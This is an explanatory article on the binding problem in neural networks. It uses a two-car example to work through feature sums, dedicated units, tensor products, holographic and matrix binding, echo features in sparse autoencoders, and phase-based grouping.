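# The binding problem for parts: how neural networks keep track of which part belongs to which whole

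## Two cars in one sum: what is lost

The binding problem is the problem of representing which features belong together. A system that sees a red circle and a blue square has to register four features and also that the red thing is the circle. The problem comes from neuroscience, where it concerns how the brain joins colour, shape, motion and sound into single objects and events. For artificial neural networks, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, define it as an inability to combine information scattered across the network flexibly and case by case. They regard it as the underlying reason networks generalise less well than people.

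Many experiments on binding use attributes, meaning properties such as colour that are not components of anything. Parts are harder to bind because a part has attributes of its own and perhaps parts of its own. Suppose a red car with steel wheels stands beside a blue car with gold wheels. Anyone looking at them can say which car has the gold wheels and, if a wheel were missing, which car it was missing from. A network can register every colour and every wheel in this scene and still be unable to answer either question.

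### Vectors, features and tokens

As a network processes an input, it computes a long list of numbers at each position in each layer, called an activation vector. A property of the input, such as the presence of red, often corresponds to a particular direction in the space of these vectors. This direction is called a feature vector. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is approximately a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. In their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have such directions, from a strong version, in which all concepts do. The strong version has counterexamples in some models, but the weak version is enough for what follows.

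Most current language and vision models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or small square patches of an image, and keeps a separate activation vector for each token at every layer. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores the others for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum information from the other tokens. Many vision models end by pooling, or averaging all the patch vectors into one vector for the whole image, or by collecting the information in a special summary token.

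Researchers look inside such models with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from the activations; a linear probe can use only a weighted sum of them. In an intervention, also called activation patching, the researcher replaces or edits activations during a run and observes how the output changes. A successful probe shows that a fact can be read from the activations, but not whether the network uses it. Shi and colleagues grade evidence on six levels, from statistical presence up to an account that predicts new behaviour. They place probes near the bottom and require an intervention for claims near the top.

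### The sum and the size of the loss

Write *r* for the feature vector of a red car, *b* for a blue car, *s* for steel wheels and *g* for gold wheels. Suppose the network represents each car by adding the vectors of its features, and the scene by adding the vectors of its cars. The original scene comes out as

(*r* + *s*) + (*b* + *g*) = *r* + *b* + *s* + *g*

and the scene with the wheels swapped as

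(*r* + *g*) + (*b* + *s*) = *r* + *b* + *s* + *g*.

The order of addition makes no difference, so the two scenes produce identical vectors. This is called the superposition catastrophe. A decoder is a function of the vector, so it gives the same answer for both scenes, and its answer about which car has the gold wheels must be wrong for one of them. If the scenes are equally common, the decoder does no better than chance. Adding layers after the sum, widening the vector or training the decoder for longer does not help.

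Background knowledge can hide the loss. If nine red cars in ten have steel wheels, a decoder that always answers "steel" for the red car will be right nine times in ten without any information about which wheels belong to which car. A good test therefore includes pairs of scenes that differ only in which features belong to which object. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, build such pairs by swapping a target object's colour or shape with that of another object in the image, which keeps the overall counts of colours and shapes the same.

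With *n* cars, *n* different colours and *n* different types of wheel, there are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 ways to pair colours with wheel types, and all of them produce the same sum. If the pairings are equally likely, the sum loses log₂(*n*!) bits. This loss grows faster than the number of cars, from 1 bit for two cars to about 2.6 for three and about 12.3 for seven, where 5,040 pairings share one vector.

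The loss grows even faster when colours can repeat. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a feature code, which lists the features that occur anywhere in a scene, from an object code, which lists the combinations of features that occur as objects. The feature code can be derived from the object code, but not the other way round, so the extra information in the object code measures how much there is to bind. For scenes in which seven colours and seven shapes are all present and can recur on several objects, they put this at 47.7 bits.

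Real networks need not add everything up. A patch that covers only the red car keeps that car's features apart from the blue one's, and a vector may hold a combination such as red-with-steel as a single feature. Models come closest to the idealised sum when they pool their patches. In crowded synthetic images, Michalkiewicz and colleagues got at most 3.5% of the swapped pairs right from a single vector for the whole image, near the chance level of 2.8%. They got 93.5% right when a learned attention step selected among the patches before combining them. They tested colours and shapes, and it is a natural inference that the same would hold for wheels and cars.

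### What parts add

With attributes such as colour and shape, one object alone poses no difficulty. It has one colour and one shape, and there is nothing to mix up until a second object arrives. Parts bring the ambiguity into a single object. The vector *s* above stood for "steel wheels", as if someone had already bound the steel to the wheels. Break it up, and let "gold" be the same feature vector whether the gold is on the wheels or on the bodywork. Then

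car + wheels + red + gold

describes a red car with gold wheels and, just as well, a gold car with red wheels. For the two cars the count goes up accordingly. Four finishes can spread over two bodies and two sets of wheels in 12 distinguishable ways, so the sum now loses about 3.6 bits where it lost 1 before.

Repeated parts add a different difficulty because their number matters. A car with four wheels differs from a car with three, whereas calling a car red twice adds no information. If *w* stands for one wheel of any kind and one of the eight wheels is removed, the sum becomes *r* + *b* + 7*w*. A network that counts accurately could determine that a wheel is missing, but not which car it is missing from. Marking each wheel with its material helps only partly. Three steel wheels and four gold ones show that the missing wheel was steel, but to conclude that the red car is missing a wheel,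 the network needs to know that the steel wheels are on the red car, and that information was lost in the addition.

The four steel wheels on the red car also resemble one another in everything except position. A feature vector describes a kind of wheel, but the question about the missing wheel concerns particular wheels. Huang and colleagues assume that no two objects share all their features, and they note that location often has to distinguish them. A car's wheels meet this assumption only if their features include position or some other label that differs from wheel to wheel. Otherwise, a list of which objects are present has one entry for "steel wheel" and cannot represent four.

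Parts can also have parts of their own. If each wheel has five bolts and one bolt is missing from the front left wheel of the red car, thirty-nine bolts remain. A network that ties bolts directly to cars could report that the red car is missing a bolt, but not which wheel is loose. One that ties bolts only to wheels could report that a steel wheel is loose, but not which car it belongs to. Finding the loose wheel requires both links, so a single label per object, shared by everything on the red car, is not enough to represent parts within parts. Huang and colleagues observe that the distinction between feature and object depends on the level of description, and that what one layer of a network treats as an object may serve the next layer as a feature. Their definition therefore applies at each level of a hierarchy, but each level has its own pairing to preserve.

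### Missing, hard to read, or crowded

The catastrophe is easy to confuse with two other conditions. In the catastrophe, two different scenes produce the same vector, so the vector lacks the information needed to tell them apart. This follows from the arithmetic and doesn't require an experiment to prove.

A network can also hold information that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose it holds two numbers: *x* is +1 if the car on the left is red and −1 if it is blue, and *y* is +1 if the left car has steel wheels and −1 if it has gold ones. The red car has the steel wheels exactly when the product *xy* is +1, so the two numbers together determine the pairing. If the four arrangements are equally common, neither number alone helps predict the pairing. A linear probe, which applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of *x* and *y*, gets at most three of the four arrangements right, while a probe that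 can multiply *x* by *y* gets all four.

Something similar happens in trained models. In the summary token of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, Huang and colleagues recovered 0.8% of the binding information beyond the features with a linear probe, 37.9% with a probe that multiplies pairs of inputs, and 42.4% with a deep network. The linear probe's result alone would have suggested that the token held almost no information about which colour went with which shape. Recovering information proves that it is present, but a probe can fail to recover information that is there. The deep network may also have missed some, though this is less of a concern.

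The term "superposition" can also cause confusion. In interpretability research, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines it as a layer of dimension *n* representing many more than *n* features. Only *n* directions can be mutually perpendicular, so some feature vectors overlap, and a readout for one feature picks up interference from others. Shi and colleagues consider three feature vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A decoder that discards negative values recovers a single active feature exactly, but if all three are active at equal strength, they cancel to zero, and the full scene is indistinguishable from an empty one.

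Crowding can also destroy information, but it blurs which features are present rather than which belong together. If the two cars' four feature vectors are perpendicular, every feature can be read out without interference, but the pairing is still lost. A crowded layer could preserve the pairing by devoting one of its overlapping directions to "red car with steel wheels", which would be readable as long as few features were active at once. The two problems are related because there are far more combinations than single features, so a network that stores combinations will soon run short of perpendicular directions.

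*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) hypothesizes that neurons responding to several features at once, such as "red" and "square", weaken a model's binding of attributes to objects. Such neurons may well cause errors, but they are weak evidence of crowding. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of perpendicular feature vectors also produces neurons with mixed responses, without losing any information. And if adding vectors together had already erased which attribute belonged to which object, untangling the neurons would not restore the pairing.

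### Where the problem comes from

The standard illustration comes from Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, who in 1961 described a system with four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere in view, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half of the visual field and one to any object in the lower half. *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, a 1995 review by von der Malsburg, adds an output neuron meant to detect a square in the upper half. It fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. If a triangle appears above a square, all four neurons respond, so the output neuron fires even though the square is in the lower half.

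An obvious fix is to have one neuron for each combination of shape and position. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2015) point out in *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* that the number of neurons then grows exponentially with the number of properties to combine, and that the system can no longer reuse what it has for new shapes. Rosenblatt's original system could detect whether a circle was at the top or the bottom even the first time it was shown one. They also suggest that machine learning could neglect the problem for so long because popular image datasets showed one object at a time, and because convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors all over an image, kept distant objects from interfering with each other.

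In neuroscience, Peter Milner took up the problem in 1974, followed by von der Malsburg in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981). Von der Malsburg traced the difficulties of conventional brain theory to a single deficiency: it had no way to express relations between active cells, such as those representing parts of the same object. He proposed that the timing of neural activity could represent the grouping. The name "superposition catastrophe" came a few years later. Greff and colleagues credit it to a 1986 paper, while von der Malsburg credits it to a 1987 book chapter.

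People make the corresponding mistake when their attention is divided. In experiments that Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt published in 1982, observers briefly saw three coloured letters with a black digit on either side. They had to report the digits first and then the letters, and they often gave a letter the colour of its neighbour, an error Treisman and Schmidt called an illusory conjunction. These errors outnumbered reports of colours or letters that had not been on the display, which suggests that observers had registered the features but not how they were paired. The finding supported feature integration theory, which Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019), in *The eye that binds*, summarise as the claim that features stay unbound and interchangeable until the observer attends to the object.

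The errors are easier to establish than their cause. David Navon and Bosmat Ehrlich objected in *Illusory conjunctions* (1995) that the conditions with more and less attention also differed in exposure time, uncertainty about location and how soon the observers reported. *Demystifying visual awareness* attributes the errors to the complexity of the double task. It adds that the experimenters had set the display time to make the task moderately difficult, and that people make the most obvious kinds of mistake at that level of difficulty. The letters also had colours but no parts with features of their own, so the experiment bears directly on attributes such as colour, but only by analogy on parts such as wheels.

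### Segregating, representing and composing

Greff and colleagues divide the binding problem by function, following a scheme of Treisman's. One function, segregation, divides raw input into objects. For the two cars, a network must determine which patches of the image belong to the red one, and whether a wheel counts as an object or as part of one. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, cite a rule of thumb from psychology that an object is whatever comes along when you grab something and pull. By that rule, a wheel is part of its car as long as it is bolted on. Greff and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the task, and conclude that labelled examples alone cannot teach a network what an object is in general.

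Representation means keeping the objects apart once the network has found them, which the sum fails to do. Greff and colleagues ask for a separation that does not depend on what the objects are, so that a network can represent a red car with gold wheels even if it has never seen one. They also ask for all objects to be represented in a common format. A plain network could avoid the superposition catastrophe by learning one set of features for the car on the left and an unrelated set for the car on the right, but then it could not easily detect that both have the same wheels.

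Composition means using the separate objects to draw inferences, for example by counting the wheels on each car, comparing the counts, and picking the car that can still be driven. A network may manage one of these tasks and fail at the next. It can assign every patch to the correct car but then average the patches together, or keep a separate vector for each car but never learn to compare them.

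## Codes for combinations: dedicated units, tensor products and matrix binding

In a plain sum of feature vectors, gold wheels add the same vector *g* whichever car they are on. One family of remedies, mostly developed by the end of the 1990s, makes a feature's contribution depend on what the feature goes with.

### One unit for each combination

The most direct way to do this is to give every combination its own unit. One unit responds to a red car with steel wheels, another to a red car with gold wheels, and two more to blue cars with each type of wheel. The original scene activates the red-steel and blue-gold units. If the cars swap wheels, the other two units respond instead, so the next layer no longer receives the same input for both scenes.

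Dedicated units have the drawback that many are needed. Eight colours and eight shapes need 64, and ten properties with ten possible values each need 10¹⁰. To register a missing wheel on a car, the units must cover every arrangement of the four wheel positions. If each position holds a steel wheel, a gold wheel or nothing, there are 3⁴ = 81 arrangements, and two body colours make 162 units. The network also cannot reuse for blue cars what it has learned about red ones, and two identical cars activate the same single unit as one car.

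Despite these drawbacks, a network may develop dedicated units on its own if it has to hold several things at once. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, argued that this happens because selective units avoid the superposition catastrophe, and that it may explain why some neurons in the cortex are so selective. They trained a recurrent network, which feeds the activity of its hidden layer back into that layer at the next step. According to Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, the network had 200 hidden units, received a list of three-letter words one at a time, and then had to switch on the output units for all the words in the list, in any order. Letters are parts of words, so this task concerns parts and not just attributes. A network that only added up letters would confuse the list "ban, cop" with "bap, con".

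The researchers varied how likely such confusions were. Lists had one, three, five or seven words, and the single words were a control because nothing is superposed. The vocabulary had 30 words or 300. With the 30-word vocabulary, the input used one unit per word, one unit per letter, or three units per letter with overlap between letters. A hidden unit counted as selective for a word if its activation, which ranged from 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.5 between that word and every other word.

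With 30 words the networks reached perfect recall, and selective units became more common as lists grew longer and input codes overlapped more. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had their own unit. With 300 words there were more words than hidden units, and no word units appeared. Networks trained on single words had no letter units either, but there were about six for lists of three and 28 for lists of five or seven. These networks recalled only about 20% of the seven-word lists, so many of the letter units came from networks that mostly failed. Letter units alone couldn't have solved the task, since they respond identically to "ban, cop" and "bap, con". Other units must have carried any information about which letters went together.

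A follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015), required recall in the right order and added lists of new words. A network trained on 300 words developed selective units and recalled new words very well, while one trained on 30 failed on new words almost completely. But as Martin points out, the network trained on 30 words recalled its familiar lists without any selective units, so it had avoided the catastrophe some other way. When the researchers removed letter units one at a time from the network trained on 300 words, accuracy on words containing that unit's letter fell by 25% on average, less than would be expected if the letter depended on one dedicated unit.

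Martin also tried to repeat the 2014 experiment but could not reproduce its main result. None of the trained networks had a unit above the 0.5 threshold, and longer lists did not produce more selective units. LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they store, got 98% of the seven-word lists from the large vocabulary entirely right, but had no selective units on those lists even by much looser thresholds. One untrained network, with large random starting weights like those of the original study, contained a unit that scored 0.498. The replication shows that a network can hold seven words at once without dedicating a unit to any of them. It does not show that the first result was a mistake, because the original training settings would not work in Martin's software and the two experiments therefore differ in several ways.

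### Units that respond to several combinations

O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, argue that the number of units explodes only if each combination has its own unit, which is unnecessary. A unit can respond to several combinations, as long as the pattern across all units still differs from scene to scene. They call this a coarse-coded conjunctive representation.

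Their smallest example has red, green and blue objects that are squares, circles or triangles. Six units each detect one colour or shape, and each scene has two objects that differ in both colour and shape. The 18 possible scenes form nine pairs, and the six units respond identically to both scenes in a pair. A seventh unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle distinguishes the two scenes in every pair. For example, it is on for a red circle with a green square and off for a red square with a green circle. For the two cars, one extra unit that responds to a red car with steel wheels is enough.

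O'Reilly and Busby then tested whether a network could learn such a code. The network was given two objects on a four-by-four grid and answered questions about what was where and how one object was positioned relative to the other. Many of its 200 hidden units came to respond to combinations of object, location and relation, while others responded to location alone or to object features alone. After training on about a quarter of the 62,400 possible inputs, the network was roughly 95% correct on familiar objects in new locations. Its accuracy levelled off at about 85% on two objects that were not in its training data.

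Sixteen on-off units are enough to give 62,400 inputs different labels, so the small number of hidden units is less remarkable than it sounds. The generalisation matters more, because critics had thought conjunctive codes were too specific to generalise. O'Reilly and Busby still did not think these codes could solve the cortex's binding problems alone, and they expected selective attention to help by limiting how many objects are processed at once.

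The number of objects does matter, because codes for pairs of features can break down in scenes with three. Suppose that units respond to pairs of properties, and consider these three cars:

- a red car with steel wheels and a white roof (*a*₁, *b*₁, *c*₂)
- a red car with gold wheels and a black roof (*a*₁, *b*₂, *c*₁)
- a blue car with steel wheels and a black roof (*a*₂, *b*₁, *c*₁)

The first car activates the unit for red with steel, the second the unit for red with a black roof, and the third the unit for steel with a black roof. These are all the pairs in a red car with steel wheels and a black roof, (*a*₁, *b*₁, *c*₁), which is not in the scene. Adding that car would not change the code, so the network cannot detect whether it is there.

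Two objects cannot produce a phantom like this. The phantom would have to combine a feature found only on the first object with one found only on the second, and no object in the scene has that pair. Tests with two objects, including O'Reilly and Busby's, therefore cannot reveal the weakness.

Counting how often each pair occurs would expose this phantom but would not solve the problem in general. The four cars (*a*₁, *b*₁, *c*₁), (*a*₁, *b*₂, *c*₂), (*a*₂, *b*₁, *c*₂) and (*a*₂, *b*₂, *c*₁) contain every possible pair exactly once, and so do the four cars with the opposite value of every property. Pair counts therefore can't distinguish these two scenes. Units for triples can, but with a fourth property, different scenes can again contain the same triples equally often. For ten properties with ten values each, the compromise still needs only 4,500 units for pairs or 120,000 for triples,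 compared with 10¹⁰ for complete combinations.

### Tensor products

The phantom arises because the units tie properties to one another rather than to a particular car. Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, published in 1990, are a general way to tie a feature to its place. They describe a structure as a set of pairs, each made up of a role (a place in the structure) and a filler (what occupies that place). *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a fraction, in which 3 might fill the role of numerator. For the cars, the roles could be "wheels of the red car" and "wheels of the blue car", and the fillers could be steel and gold.

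Each role and each filler has a vector. To bind a filler **f** to a role **r**, one multiplies every entry of **f** by every entry of **r** and arranges the products in a grid. This grid is the outer product, written **f** ⊗ **r**. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of the grids:

*T* = **f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …

In this example, steel is the vector (1, 2) and gold is (3, 1). The red car's role is (1, 1) and the blue car's is (1, −1). Binding steel to the red car gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and binding gold to the blue car gives one with rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). The sum of the two grids has rows (4, −2) and (3, 1). The table compares the columns of this sum with those of the swapped scene.

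| | Steel on red, gold on blue | Gold on red, steel on blue |
|---|---|---|
| First column | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Second column | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Red car's wheels: add the columns and halve | (1, 2), steel | (3, 1), gold |
| Blue car's wheels: subtract the second from the first and halve | (3, 1), gold | (1, 2), steel |

The first column is the sum of steel and gold, which is the same for both scenes, as in the superposition catastrophe. The second column is the difference between the red car's wheels and the blue car's. Its sign flips when the wheels change places, so it encodes which wheels belong to which car.

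Reading a filler back out is called unbinding. In the example, it means multiplying the grid by the role vector and dividing by 2, the role's squared length. The result is exact because the two role vectors are perpendicular. More generally, Zhang and McCoy (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that exact unbinding is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each role then needs an unbinding vector that gives 1 when multiplied with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's. Linear independence requires the role vectors to have at least as many entries as there are roles.

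Dedicated units are the special case in which every role and filler vector contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so each cell of the grid stands for one combination. With other vectors, every combination spreads over many cells. In both cases, unbinding returns the same steel vector from either car, so a network that has learned to recognise steel wheels on one can recognise them on the other. This is the common format that Greff and colleagues asked for. The phantom also disappears, as long as the code binds all of a car's properties to that car's role. Unbinding the first car in the list above returns red, steel and white roof, with nothing from the other two cars.

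The missing wheel requires a role for each wheel. One can build it from a vector for the wheel's position and a vector for its car, so that a single wheel contributes

steel ⊗ front left ⊗ red car.

The scene with one wheel missing is the sum of seven such products. Unbinding first with the red car and then with front left returns steel if that wheel is there and zeros if it is not, so a result of zeros identifies both the car and the position of the missing wheel.

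A wheel with features of its own can replace "steel" in this product. Its description might be steel ⊗ rim + rubber ⊗ tyre, and binding that to a position and a car adds two more factors. Each factor multiplies the size of the representation. If all vectors have 10 entries, the description of a wheel takes 100 numbers, the wheel in its position 1,000, and the wheel on its car 10,000. Going one level further down, to the bolts, takes 100,000. With vectors of 100 entries, the wheel on its car takes 100 million numbers. Different depths also produce arrays of different shapes, so the colour of the bodywork, which is bound only to the car, cannot be added directly to the material of a rim. The network needs either a separate store for each depth or dummy roles that make the shapes match.

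### Keeping the vector the same length

Much of the later work on such codes looks for ways to avoid this growth. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe it as a collection of tricks for getting the outer product back into a vector of the original length. Tony Plate's version from the 1990s, holographic reduced representations, uses an operation called circular convolution. It adds up the cells of the grid along its diagonals, which wrap round at the edges. For two vectors *x* and *y* with three entries, the result is

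*z*₀ = *x*₀*y*₀ + *x*₁*y*₂ + *x*₂*y*₁
*z*₁ = *x*₀*y*₁ + *x*₁*y*₀ + *x*₂*y*₂
*z*₂ = *x*₀*y*₂ + *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₀

Nine products go into three numbers, and in general *n*² products go into *n* numbers, so most of the detail in the grid is lost. With long random vectors, however, convolving the result with a rearranged copy of the role vector undoes the binding to a good approximation. The copy keeps the first entry in place and reverses the order of the others. For the two cars, unbinding with the red car's role gives the steel vector plus noise. Some of the noise comes from the folding and some from the gold wheels, which are still in the sum.

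The noisy result then goes to a clean-up memory, which stores every vector that could be the answer and returns the one most similar to the result, here steel. This works because long random vectors hardly resemble one another. The typical similarity between two of them is proportional to 1/√*n*, so longer vectors can hold more pairs before the clean-up memory starts to make mistakes.

The bound vector has the same length as the vectors it combines, so it can itself be used as a filler. A bolt can go into a wheel and the wheel into a car while the number of entries stays at *n*. However, each level adds noise. Reading out a bolt reliably may require cleaning up the wheel first, and the clean-up memory then has to contain whole wheels as well as materials and colours. A missing wheel is also harder to detect than with the full tensor product, which has exact zeros in the wheel's place. Here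 that place holds noise, and a clean-up memory that always returns the best match will return a wheel anyway, so it needs a threshold below which it returns nothing.

In *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) used a simpler operation for the same purpose. Raven's matrices are visual puzzles in which the solver completes a grid of panels by working out its rules. The researchers gave each type, size, colour and position a random vector of 512 entries, all +1 or −1, and represented an object by multiplying its four vectors entry by entry. They represented a panel by adding its object vectors and keeping only the sign of each entry. Since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1, multiplying by the same vector again undoes the binding. The 512 entries were enough for 6,600 nearly perpendicular object vectors, one for each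 combination of the four attributes. The complete system averaged 87.7% correct on a standard set of these puzzles.

A trained network still had to convert the images into this code, and there the gain was smaller. Hersche and colleagues found that the network could not produce the right vectors for objects with new combinations of attributes. A modified code that mixed multiplication with addition raised performance on these objects to at most 72%. The difficulty probably comes from the multiplication, which makes the vector for a red square almost perpendicular to the vector for a red triangle, so training on one helps the network little with the other. The vector for a new combination can be computed from the vectors for its attributes, but a network that learns from examples of the multiplied vectors faces much the same problem as it does with dedicated units. The network did generalise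 to new combinations of familiar objects, which only require adding the objects' vectors.

This kind of multiplication is also awkward for parts within parts. If the code for the front bolt of the front wheel uses the role "front" twice, the two copies cancel and the role disappears. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a remedy for the equivalent operation on vectors of zeros and ones. It shuffles the entries of one vector in a fixed way before combining it with the other.

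### Where the roles come from

All these codes assume that suitable role vectors already exist. In the worked example the roles could come from the colours of the bodies, because one car was red and the other blue. If both cars are red, both roles become the same vector **p**, and

steel ⊗ **p** + gold ⊗ **p** = (steel + gold) ⊗ **p**.

Unbinding now returns the sum of the two wheel vectors, so the pairing is lost again. Two cars of the same kind need roles based on something other than their kind, such as location in the image, order of mention in a text, or an arbitrary label. Some language models seem to label an entity and its attributes with identifier vectors in this way.

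A network that uses location as the role has to update its roles whenever a car moves. An arbitrary label can stay the same, but the network has to give it to everything on one car and nothing on the other, so it must already have worked out which wheels are on which car. Greff and colleagues separate the problem of representing objects from the problem of segregating them. A tensor product solves the first and leaves the second to some earlier process.

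One proposal is that attention supplies the roles in transformers. For every token, attention computes a key, which helps determine how much other tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets keys as roles and values as fillers, and expects the comparison to hold best when keys are nearly perpendicular and attention concentrates on a few tokens. But a key is computed from the token's own activation vector, so two tokens that stand for identical red cars will have identical keys unless their positions or surroundings have already made their vectors different. The proposal therefore shows how attention could use a difference between the two cars, but not how that difference arises.

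### Matrix binding and echo features

Wattenberg and Viégas consider a form of binding that looks more like what transformers do. To represent an ordered pair of vectors *x* and *y*, it multiplies each by its own fixed matrix and adds the results:

*r* = *Ax* + *By*

Let *x* describe the first car and *y* the second. The simplest matrices would copy *x* into the first half of a longer vector and *y* into the second half. Random matrices that preserve lengths and angles work almost as well without needing a longer vector. They turn the two descriptions in unrelated directions, so *A* applied to "gold wheels" is nearly perpendicular to *B* applied to "gold wheels". To check whether the first car has gold wheels, the network compares *r* with *A* applied to "gold wheels". The result contains some interference, which increases with the number of features and roles.

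Parts of parts are encoded by multiplying by more matrices. If one matrix places a bolt in a wheel and another places a wheel on a car, the bolt's vector is multiplied by the first and then the second. The order of multiplication matters, so different routes through the hierarchy generally give different directions. The vector has the same number of dimensions at any depth, but more parts have to share them.

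A transformer's attention layer multiplies information from other tokens by a matrix and adds the result to the current token's vector, much like *r* = *x* + *Ay*. Wattenberg and Viégas call the resemblance suggestive but not exact. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, their matrices pass on only part of the information, and different matrices are not guaranteed to turn features in nearly perpendicular directions.

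Matrix binding is closely related to tensor products, because binding a filler to a fixed role with a tensor product and then applying any linear map is equivalent to multiplying the filler by a matrix specific to that role. Zhang and McCoy used a tensor product followed by such a map to approximate the activations of several language models. Their sentences all followed the pattern "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, and the roles were subject, verb and object. The fitted formula explained more than 60% of the variation in the activation vector at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They also used the formula to compute how a new subject should change the activations. Editing the activations accordingly changed the output in almost exactly the same way as copying in the activations from a sentence with that subject.

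The approximation could have fitted just as well if "actor" as subject and "actor" as object had nothing in common inside the model. For the interventions, it had 128 dimensions for fillers and four for roles, more than the 82 words and three roles required, so it could have given every pairing of word and role its own unrelated vector. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy left some pairings out of the training data, and the approximation still worked for them, which is possible only if the same word has something in common across roles. This evidence concerns grammatical roles in one type of sentence. Applying it to the wheels of cars is an inference, and vision models may differ. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a study that searched for such codes in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and got largely negative results.

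Researchers often look inside models with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions, or dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Wattenberg and Viégas predict that if a model uses matrix binding, the dictionary will contain "echo features", duplicates of the same concept for different roles. Gold wheels on the first car and gold wheels on the second would have separate entries, with nothing to show that the two are related. If each of the eight wheel positions had its own matrix, "gold wheel" could appear eight times. Codes based on outer products could produce even more entries, up to *m*² for *m* original features, and many of those combinations would be too rare for the autoencoder to find.

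Echoes would also make a model harder to control. Someone trying to remove gold wheels from its representation of the scene might subtract one version and leave the other. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's features to each token. A probe for toxic language, trained on the model's representation of a harmless last word, would detect only the transformed copy. The model's next word might depend mainly on the original version, in which case the direction that best detects toxicity would suppress it poorly.

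In 2024 they considered it an open question whether real networks behave like this, and proposed a test. A single linear transformation that mapped many dictionary entries onto their apparent duplicates would be strong evidence for echoes. Two studies from 2026 come close to this test but don't carry it out.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) examines OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the state of the board from its activations with 99% accuracy, using 192 directions, one for each of three states (empty, own piece, opponent's piece) on each of 64 squares. The paper's probe instead has one vector for each square, one for each state, and a shared map that combines them. It also reached 99% accuracy, with little more than half as many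 parameters, and edits based on it changed the model's predicted moves as intended. A single shared vector can thus help generate all 64 directions for "opponent's piece", much as with echo features.

But the 192 directions came from probes that the researchers had trained for each square, not from a dictionary that contained duplicates. A control experiment also weakens the parallel. Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with sums of random vectors, one for every combination of square and state, so that the vectors for the same state had nothing in common. The factored probe again reached 99%, so its accuracy does not show that OthelloGPT builds the directions from shared parts. Similarities among the learned square vectors did follow the board's layout more closely for the real model than for the random vectors, but that is evidence about the squares, not about repeated pieces.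 Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model uses tensor products, and they list as an open question whether some dictionary entries are combinations of this kind.

Zhang and McCoy trained sparse autoencoders and compared the entries with a list of concepts, such as "actor as subject", that they had drawn up in advance. They scored each entry by the probability that it is more active in a sentence with the concept than in one without it. In the three language models, the entries found without labels scored between 94% and 98%. But an entry for "actor" in any role would score about 99%, because it would go wrong only on sentences with an actor as object, which are rare among sentences covering 77 occupations. The high scores therefore do not show that the dictionary had separate entries for the two roles.

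Echoes may be harder to recognise in ordinary text than in these controlled sentences. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that sets of active dictionary entries combined predictably on synthetic inputs, but that their changes did not match changes in meaning on natural text. A search for echoes in natural text would have to distinguish copies of a concept in different roles from entries that shift with the context for other reasons.

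## Grouping by timing: synchrony and phase

Dedicated units and tensor products bind a feature to its object by changing the numbers that represent the feature. In 1981 von der Malsburg proposed keeping the representation the same and changing when the feature's unit fires. The units for the red car and its steel wheels fire together, and those for the blue car and its gold wheels fire together a moment later. He also proposed that synapses, the connections between cells, would switch rapidly between conducting and not conducting, depending on how closely the cells' firing matched.

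If the units fire rhythmically, the timing of each one becomes a phase, an angle between 0° and 360° that gives its position in the cycle. A feature then has a strength *a* and a phase θ, which together make an arrow:

*z* = *a* (cos θ, sin θ)

The arrow's length shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows what it belongs with.

| Feature | Strength in both scenes | Phase, original scene | Phase, wheels swapped |
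|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0° | 0° |
| Blue | 1 | 180° | 180° |
| Steel wheels | 1 | 0° | 180° |
| Gold wheels | 1 | 180° | 0° |

The two scenes have identical strengths, which is the superposition catastrophe again, but their phases differ. Only the differences between phases matter, because shifting all four phases by the same angle leaves the grouping unchanged. A phase is therefore an arbitrary label, and two identical red cars can have different phases.

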